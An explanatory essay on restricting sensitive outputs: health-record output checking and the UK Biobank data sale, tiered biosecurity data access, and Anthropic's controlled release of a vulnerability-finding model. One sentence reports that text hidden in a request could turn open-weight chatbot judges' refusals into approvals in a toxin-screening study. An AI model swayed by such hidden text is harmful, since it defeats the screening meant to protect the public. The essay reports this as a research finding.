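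SAIL and OpenSAFELY restrict access to health records in different ways. SAIL, based at Swansea University, holds linked health records for people in Wales. Approved researchers log in to a remote desktop, where they can work with individual records, with names removed, but can't copy files out. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere set up OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study Covid-19. Its users write their analysis code using made-up data, then the system runs the code on real records from English GP surgeries and shows them only summary results.

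OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of every job it runs on real records, so outsiders can see what analyses each researcher ran without seeing the records themselves. Neither Udio nor Sora offered this kind of auditing.

### How output checking works

The details vary, but a typical check has four steps:

1. The researcher selects the files to release and explains what each one shows, including how many people are behind every number.
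2. A trained checker looks for anything that could describe one person. Small counts are the obvious danger, but a maximum or minimum is also somebody's actual value, and a dot on a graph may be a single patient.
3. The checker approves the file, refuses it, or asks for a change, such as merging two age groups.
4. The system releases the approved files and keeps a record of them.

The second step is harder than it sounds, because two tables that are harmless on their own can reveal private information when compared. Suppose a surgery has only one patient aged 90 or over. If a researcher asks for the number of adults there who have been diagnosed with depression, then asks for the same table without patients aged 90 or over, the difference between the two numbers shows whether that patient has been diagnosed.

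| | Adults | With depression |
|---|---|---|
| First table: all adults | 412 | 24 |
| Second table: adults under 90 | 411 | 23 |
| First table minus second | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the surgery's one very old patient now knows that this person has depression. Both tables would satisfy a rule that forbids counts below ten, since every number in them is larger. The checker also has to apply the rule to the differences between tables, by comparing each new table with everything the project has already released.

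Rounding makes this kind of subtraction less useful. If the operator rounds every count to the nearest five, both tables show 410 adults and 25 with depression, so the difference is zero. OpenSAFELY has combined the two rules, removing counts of seven or fewer and rounding the rest to the nearest five.

Rounding can still fail by chance. If the true counts had been 23 and 22, they would have been rounded to 25 and 20, which shows that at least one patient aged 90 or over has the diagnosis. Because only one patient is that old, this would reveal that patient's diagnosis. A careful checker therefore looks at the differences between counts even when they are rounded.

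### UK Biobank's platform had no output check

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it vetted researchers and then let them download records without names or other direct identifiers. It launched a cloud platform in 2021, and in 2024 it made the platform the only way for nearly all new projects to access the data.

The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own data files. Researchers could still download their results, but nobody checked whether those files really contained results. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to have no output checking.

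A month later an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's investigation in June. Staff had found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, most of them for consultancy or public statistics. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 people.

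The committee believes the people responsible altered the records before exporting them from the platform. In two of the three cases, the institution said somebody outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. UK Biobank had vetted the account holders but couldn't tell who was using their accounts. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, though the committee admits it relied heavily on what the institutions told it.

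Tracing worked better than prevention. UK Biobank's analysts could link the data to a particular project from just a screenshot in a listing, by matching the participants' coded identifiers against the ones they had issued. The identifiers worked like a watermark that identifies the recipient, although in one case the screenshot pointed to one project and the dataset to another. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all the listings, so without the tip UK Biobank might never have investigated.

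### Copies from before the platform

Before the 2024 change, about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download UK Biobank's data. As of June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies. Checks on what leaves the platform don't affect copies that were already downloaded.

Some of the old copies leak by accident. Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish their code, and researchers sometimes upload participants' data with it. UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub between July and December 2025, according to The Next Web. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says there were hundreds of public leaks over a year.

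People disagree about how much harm these leaks could do. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), told participants in March that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years. Rocher replies that two facts about a person can be enough to find them in the leaked data, as the Guardian showed. Both statements can be true, because the participant in the Guardian's test had cooperated. But the lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, since anyone who identified a participant to embarrass or blackmail them would be unlikely to tell UK Biobank.

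### What UK Biobank changed

UK Biobank had already responded to the accidental leaks with compulsory training, daily automated scans for misplaced data, and penalties for researchers who exposed it. UK Biobank reports that it suspended access for a major American university because one researcher had been careless. After the sale listings, it banned the institutions involved and closed the whole platform. Its board accepted nine recommendations, including a dedicated security team, an outside security review, audits of whether institutions had deleted old data, and a check on everything that leaves the platform.

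The reopening plan restricts downloads in stages. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that at first they would be unable to download any results. Manual checking with "only limited capacity" would follow later in 2026, and an automated system by early 2027. Before they regain access, institutions must confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, which gives them a much stronger reason to respond than a reminder letter did. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that the platform will also block uploads from untrusted sources.

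Researchers were supposed to start returning in September, but this was delayed. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) described the reopening as still to come on 13 November. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to hear about a "staged reopening" on 16 December.

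Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that vetting people before they get access is not enough, and that oversight has to continue for as long as they use the data. UK Biobank's two cases of borrowed logins support this, because another round of vetting would not have caught people who had never applied.

### The cost, delay and errors of checking

Nearly 5,000 researchers use UK Biobank's platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. At an assumed £50,000 each per year, that would cost £4 million a year. Smaller environments need fewer people, but the work grows with the number of files, so a popular service can't avoid the expense.

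UK Biobank therefore wants software to make most of the decisions. Its tender notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), offers about £2 million for an initial three-year contract, not counting the user interface. The software will rate each file green for release, red for refusal, or amber if the answer is unclear. It will also give every researcher a confidence score based on their past behaviour, and this score will determine how staff review the amber files.

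The score could save a lot of work, but the Xianyu cases expose a weakness in it. Someone who uses a colleague's login also benefits from that colleague's good record. The more the system relaxes its checks for trusted accounts, the more valuable those accounts become to a thief. UK Biobank could limit this by adding checks when an account suddenly behaves differently or exports unusually large files.

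There is little public evidence on how often checkers make mistakes. The tender notice describes manual checking as costly and not "a failsafe", but gives no error rate. Operators could measure the rate by adding test files with known problems to the queue and counting how many the checkers release. They would also need to count the harmless files that checkers refuse, since those refusals delay research without protecting anybody.

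The oversight committee is too confident in expecting that, with output checks in place, an incident like this one "should no longer be possible". A check would stop somebody from exporting an obvious table of patient records, but a determined insider could disguise the records or export them in small pieces.

Adding the checks late also meant that researchers lost access to the platform for more than half a year, and UK Biobank extended every project by six months to compensate. The lack of checks had held back research even before the closure, because in 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs. They had therefore accepted that GP records needed these checks, while the platform ran without them for all other data.

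### Five levels of biological data

AI models for biology learn from large collections of genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the small part of this data that could teach a model to make viruses more dangerous should not be open to everyone.

The protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2 both did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers excluded viral data from training. But Evo 2 is open-weight, so others could train it on the missing data. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers retrained it on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model therefore protects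 little if anybody can get the same data elsewhere.

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, usage logs, limits on the amount of data |
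| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and avoid detection | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, a secure environment with further monitoring |

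The higher the level, the more harm a model could do and the stricter the controls. At the lower levels, researchers can still receive the data, and the controls mainly help identify who misused it. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers run their code where the data is held, as in OpenSAFELY.

The biological version of the Five Safes adds two rules about outputs. Researchers couldn't export the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. Checkers would screen results for dangerous sequences, usable laboratory instructions and advice on improving a pathogen. In the strictest case, only statistics and vetted summaries could leave the environment.

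A blanket rule for weights makes sense because nobody can read a model's weights and see what information they contain. UK Biobank's committee is similarly concerned that somebody might prompt a model trained on participants' health records to reproduce them. A human checker can spot a table with 500,000 rows of patient data but could miss the same information in a trained model.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the system. The board would write rules for all scientists, including those in private companies, who are often not covered by the rules attached to government grants. Researchers would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal it. The proposal includes these protections because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and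 scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

### Where the proposal is uncertain

Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses. They assume that a model needs data closely related to its task, for example that it needs laboratory measurements of how viruses spread to predict how a virus will spread. But several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses reproduce. If models can learn the dangerous properties from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, guarding the measurements would achieve much less and the levels would need to change.

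The proposal also covers only newly created data. Public databases already contain many virus sequences, and nobody can recall the copies. The proposal's value would therefore grow slowly, as new experiments produced better data than the public collections contain. It would help most with measurements that are expensive to repeat and least with sequences that any competent laboratory could obtain again.

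Existing secure environments do not show that the plan would work at the necessary scale, because health researchers mostly run statistical analyses in them, while training a large biological model can require a specialised computing cluster. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such environments would be expensive and suggest that Congress pay to build one, with users' fees covering some of the running costs. Without that funding, the rules would favour rich institutions over small laboratories.

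Some of the supporting technology is also immature. Watermarks in biological data are hard to preserve through edits and laboratory work, and systems that look for suspicious behaviour need a record of normal behaviour for comparison. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could move the work abroad.

Being too careful could do harm, because sharing data quickly during a serious outbreak saves lives. The proposal would therefore lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing one. That exception is sensible, but it means the most useful data about a new pandemic virus would become public while many people were studying it, and would stay public afterwards.

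### If the output is a designed protein or genome

Health data is easier to check than a newly designed protein. UK Biobank's software can compare a suspect file with the original records, but a checker may have nothing to compare a new protein with.

A designed protein can do the same job as a dangerous natural one but have a very different sequence. In harmless cases described by Chan and colleagues, AI models have designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one, and working antibacterial enzymes that share as little as 31% with natural ones. A screen that checks for similarity to listed sequences could miss a harmful design that differs this much from all of them.

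Checkers could also easily make the opposite mistake and refuse every unfamiliar sequence, which would block most of the medicines and vaccines that researchers hope to design. An unfamiliar sequence is usually harmless, and Chan and colleagues stress that a high-consequence pathogen would probably need several further properties, such as spreading well and evading immunity.

A better check would predict what a sequence does. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested such a classifier on safe stand-ins for toxins. It caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of harmless sequences, though the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 89%. They have not yet built the classifier into their screening system. They also tried using chatbots as judges, but these were unreliable. With some of the open-weight models, text hidden in the request could turn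 a refusal into an approval.

A detection rate of 72% is far too low when a single escape matters. If this classifier judged ten dangerous designs independently, the chance that at least one got through would be about 96%, by the single-copy formula. It would also flag about 110 of every 10,000 harmless designs, and an expert would have to examine each flagged design without a reliable way to tell what it does.

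Sequences are also very short. A protein of 300 building blocks is a string of 300 letters, which a person could copy by hand in a few minutes or photograph on one screen. A locked environment can make half a million patient records hard to steal because there is so much data to take, but it can't make one short string hard to steal if the researcher can see it.

Lampson's suggestion of limiting how much information leaks doesn't help much either. Each of the 300 letters is one of 20 possible building blocks and carries about 4.3 bits, so the whole design is about 1,300 bits. A hidden channel that leaked one bit a second could carry it out in 22 minutes. The same channel would need almost six days to leak one yes-or-no fact about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants.

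An environment could instead hide the sequence from the person who asked for it. It could send the design directly to an approved laboratory and return only the test results, much as OpenSAFELY returns statistics without showing the records. That might work for early experiments, but it would stop working once the researcher needed a physical sample, because anyone with the sample could have it sequenced.

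### DNA synthesis as a second gate

Unlike a leaked song, a leaked protein design is only text until somebody makes the protein. Researchers usually order the DNA for a new design from a company that manufactures it. Many of these companies check orders against databases of dangerous sequences and ask questions if they find a match or the customer seems suspicious. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point between a digital design and a physical molecule.

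Checks at synthesis companies have one great advantage over a confined platform, which is that they don't depend on where a design came from. A company can stop a sequence from an open-weight model, a leaked file or a person's own notes, and it can still act after confinement has failed.

However, a design that looks unlike anything known may get past both screens. If the company's screen also caught 72% of dangerous designs, and its mistakes were independent of the platform's, about 8% would pass both. The chance that at least one of ten dangerous designs got through would then fall from 96% to 56%. If the screens tend to miss the same designs, the improvement would probably be smaller.

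Researchers have already found and partly fixed one such weakness. Ali and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wittmann and colleagues showed that open-source design tools could produce altered versions of proteins of concern that existing screens missed. Wittmann's team then worked with four synthesis companies on software updates that improved detection.

Screening DNA orders also leaves gaps. Laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines without placing an order, so the machines would need their own controls. Screening also covers only the sequence, not how the customer plans to use it, which the operator of a secure environment would know from the approved project.

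Making a design work takes laboratory skill as well as DNA. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Another study found that novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as others on digital biology tasks. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps more with digital work than physical work. Some researchers think such studies understate the danger, and the models have improved since.

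### Tiered access and the pressure to open

Developers can also control who receives dangerous biological information. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for chatbots. For general users, models would refuse a narrow set of questions with catastrophic potential. They would answer questions about sensitive but legitimate research only for verified scientists, and ordinary biology questions for everyone. Companies have made similar arrangements for models that find software flaws.

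Marshall and colleagues wrote 542 test questions so that developers can check whether a model draws these lines in the right places. The benchmark measures two kinds of failure, answering too much and refusing harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues also want companies to agree on the lines, because a person refused by one model can ask another and piece the answers together.

The most hazardous work would need both tiered access, which reduces the number of people who could leak an answer, and a secure environment, which tries to limit what each of them could take.

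AlphaFold 3 shows how hard it can be to keep a popular scientific model behind an interface. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in Nature in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind withheld the code, and scientists could use the model only through a web server, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules. These limits controlled access to the model but did not confine its outputs, because scientists could download the predictions.

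Hundreds of scientists protested in an open letter that other researchers couldn't properly test the published claims and that Nature normally requires authors to share their code. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. Biosecurity was only part of the debate, since Isomorphic Labs had a commercial interest in using the model to develop drugs.

The Chinese company Baidu and the American start-up Chai Discovery had released their own models with similar designs by September. DeepMind did not publish its code until November, when it also offered the weights to academics who applied for them. A few days later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a comparable model that anyone could use, including companies.

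Restricting AlphaFold 3 to a server therefore gave DeepMind only a few months before substitutes appeared. The episode is an imperfect guide to dangerous biology, because few scientists considered AlphaFold 3 hazardous and many had a good reason to copy it. There would be less pressure to copy a model that most researchers agreed was dangerous. But Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open-source.

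Rivals could rebuild AlphaFold 3 so quickly partly because DeepMind had described the method in detail and the main training data was public. Scientists had been depositing protein structures in the open Protein Data Bank for decades. This is a good argument for controlling data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, instead of relying on each developer to guard its model. If the crucial measurements existed only inside secure environments, a competitor would have to repeat the experiments to build a substitute.

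## Vulnerability-finding models: keeping security flaws secret until they are fixed

A software flaw has to be kept secret only for a limited time, because it is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the repair, whereas a design for a dangerous pathogen could stay dangerous for decades. Security researchers have long kept the flaws they find secret temporarily. In April 2026 Anthropic began doing this on a much larger scale, with flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

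### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release publicly. Instead, on 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source code. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

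Project Glasswing restricts access to the model but doesn't confine the results to Anthropic's systems. Udio had to keep songs on its platform because its users wanted to take them elsewhere. But a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has a strong reason to keep it secret until it is fixed, so Anthropic could leave its partners to guard their own findings. People whom Anthropic had not approved have reportedly gained access to the model at least once.

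### What the model found

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over the network. They also tested the model on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these exploits might not have worked against a complete browser.

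The model also lets beginners do work that few experts can do. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, the project's partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, with the results below.

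| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked the estimate | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers had released a repair | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked for them. Independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes these figures more convincing than a company's usual claims about its product. About 91% of the flaws they checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. In April, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two severity figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the larger sample suggests that the model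 overstates severity more often than the April results implied.

Thousands of probable flaws were therefore still secret in May. If each of the 6,202 had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the single-copy formula implies that at least one would almost certainly leak.

### From a private report to a public one

Security researchers call their usual practice coordinated disclosure. It has five steps:

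1. The finder checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, and release it.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details, so that others can check the finding and learn from it.

By convention, the person who finds a flaw publishes it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch comes sooner. The deadline pressures maintainers who might otherwise ignore a report, and the 45 days give users time to update.

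Carlini and colleagues mentioned secret findings in April. Anthropic promised to publish the details of each flaw no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting it. That limit doesn't count the time a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue before Anthropic reports it. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting in that queue.

The queue exists because checking and repairing flaws takes much more human work than finding them. Maintainers needed an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, although many of the reports were recent.

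Several groups also handle each finding, including Anthropic's staff, outside checkers and the maintainers. Anyone who stole Anthropic's collection of unrepaired flaws would have a ready-made set of targets. Faster patching would reduce this danger by shrinking the collection.

### Proving that a secret finding exists

Secrecy makes an AI company's claims hard to check. In April, Carlini and colleagues could describe fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found, because maintainers had not yet patched the rest. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the examples given at launch "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

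Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing cryptographic hashes of some secret reports and exploits. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, while changing even one letter gives a completely different code. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3, set to produce codes of 224 bits, which it prints as 56 characters. The method works as follows:

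1. Anthropic writes a report R about a flaw and computes its code, h = H(R).
2. It publishes h and keeps R secret.
3. After the repair, it publishes R.
4. Anyone can compute H(R) and check that the result equals h.

This depends on two properties of the hash function. Nobody can feasibly recover R from h, so the code doesn't help attackers. Anthropic also can't feasibly find two different documents with the same code, since a blind search would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make. A match therefore proves that Anthropic already had that exact document when it published the code.

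If the document is short and predictable, an attacker could work out its contents by computing the codes of many guesses and looking for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before computing the code.

A document's code proves very little until Anthropic publishes the document. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file behind the code could be empty. They published only 15 codes, although Anthropic had thousands of findings, so nobody can use the codes to check the total or count the false alarms. Anthropic's own deadline for replacing the codes with the documents was 20 August at the latest for flaws it had reported by 7 April.

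Other confined platforms could use hashes to make their generation logs easier to audit. If a provider published a hash of each day's log, an auditor who later received the log could tell whether anybody had changed it. The hash wouldn't show whether the provider had left something out of the log before hashing it.

### The gap between repair and installation

Releasing a patch can make a flaw more dangerous for a while, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

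AI models have made this gap more dangerous. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Keeping the bug report private does little good if an attacker can learn enough from the fix to build an exploit. Anthropic likewise warns that people who haven't installed a published fix face a much larger threat than before.

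Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and faster releases. With automatic updates, the danger might last only days after the patch comes out. But an old hospital machine that nobody updates might stay vulnerable forever, so no publication date would be safe for it.

### What rivals can learn from ordinary answers

Even if every flaw stays secret, a model's other answers can help somebody build another model that finds flaws. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they can also distill a competitor's model.

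Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |

That is an average of about 700 exchanges per account. Shevlane suggested query quotas as a defence against copying, but a limit low enough to stop accounts like these would also stop many honest programmers.

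Anthropic could trace the accounts because it had records of their activity, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But it could not take back answers the laboratories had already collected. Confining the outputs to its platform wouldn't have helped much either, since most people who program with a model need to use its answers elsewhere.

The campaigns came to light before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and they mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which are all useful for hacking. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer who copied only harmless programming answers might therefore still gain some of that ability.

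The figures count the answers the laboratories collected and don't measure how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports American restrictions on selling them advanced chips, so it has an interest in emphasising the copying. But according to Just Security, OpenAI has also complained, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around the company's restrictions to collect outputs systematically.

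### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model in that estimate was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI compared models on short security tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. It warned that the results didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

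The lag differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. In Z.ai's results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% scored by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

A rough timetable shows whether the lag is long enough for coordinated disclosure. The 30 days for checking a flaw are an assumption, and the other numbers come from the average repair time and the disclosure deadlines above.

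| | Average repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the flaw | 30 days | 30 days |
| Writing the patch | 14 days | 90 days |
| Giving users time to install it | 45 days | 45 days |
| Total | 89 days | 165 days |

A four-month lag is about 120 days, which is enough for an average repair but not a slow one. Six months is enough for either, but only if the closed model finds the flaw on the day it becomes available. If it finds the flaw three months later, defenders have about 90 days left, and a slow repair would take almost twice that.

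Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the time it announced the model, Z.ai had documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. A two-week delay would give maintainers just enough time for an average repair and leave users no time to install it.

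### Wider access in stages

Anthropic has since widened access to models of this kind, though it still keeps the least restricted versions for approved users.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls on both models |
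| 1 July | Fable 5 became available again |
| 21 August | Business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code |
| September | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic removed some of the safeguards from Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, blocks security work that could help either attackers or defenders. A week before releasing it, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic evidently decided that the new blocks were sufficient. One of its product managers told Axios that they were deliberately conservative and would stop some legitimate work.

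In August Anthropic tried an approach closer to output confinement. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives customers only its findings and suggested repairs. Customers can't ask the model to write an exploit, but many more people can benefit from it without direct access. An attacker could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the service is meant for scanning code that the customer owns. Ownership is harder to judge for open-source code, because anybody can copy it.

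The October programme went further by including Mythos 5.1 at all three levels of access, though security professionals still have to qualify. TechSpot reported in September that Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1 to approved life-science organisations.

### The dispute over gatekeeping

Supporters of restricted release argue that defenders need time. AISI describes the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as a period when those with access to the best systems can prepare. Early results support this argument, because Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws before a comparable model became widely available. Many people outside the programme also benefited, since anyone who installs a repaired version of Firefox is safer.

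That indirect benefit doesn't reach everybody. When Mozilla repairs its browser, the flaws in a hospital's custom software remain. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time, at most one in a thousand of that number.

Critics also object to private companies choosing which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI was vetting users under a similar system. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity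 program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

Access also depends on an organisation's country. The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a group of American organisations, according to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates. Attackers can target a flaw in widely used software in any country, so excluding foreign defenders makes little technical sense unless the worry is that they would misuse the model or lose control of it.

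The US government has also taken a role in controlling access to models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine powerful models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received them. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that developers could also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

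Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. He points out in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), that the government had still not published its framework in October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation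 for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also argues that the voluntary programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

Conner's main concern is political abuse. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, he imagines the government secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

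A more commercial objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that the American government can switch off overnight. Some may instead choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch off remotely. Defenders whom Anthropic turns down could also use these models, and GLM-5.3's results suggest that it would be a good alternative for finding flaws.

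Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is much easier to justify than keeping secret who gets access and why. Publishing the government's framework would not reveal where any flaw is. Anthropic has roughly described its own criteria, saying that new partners must meet security requirements and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could publish the full criteria and hear appeals from organisations that were denied access.
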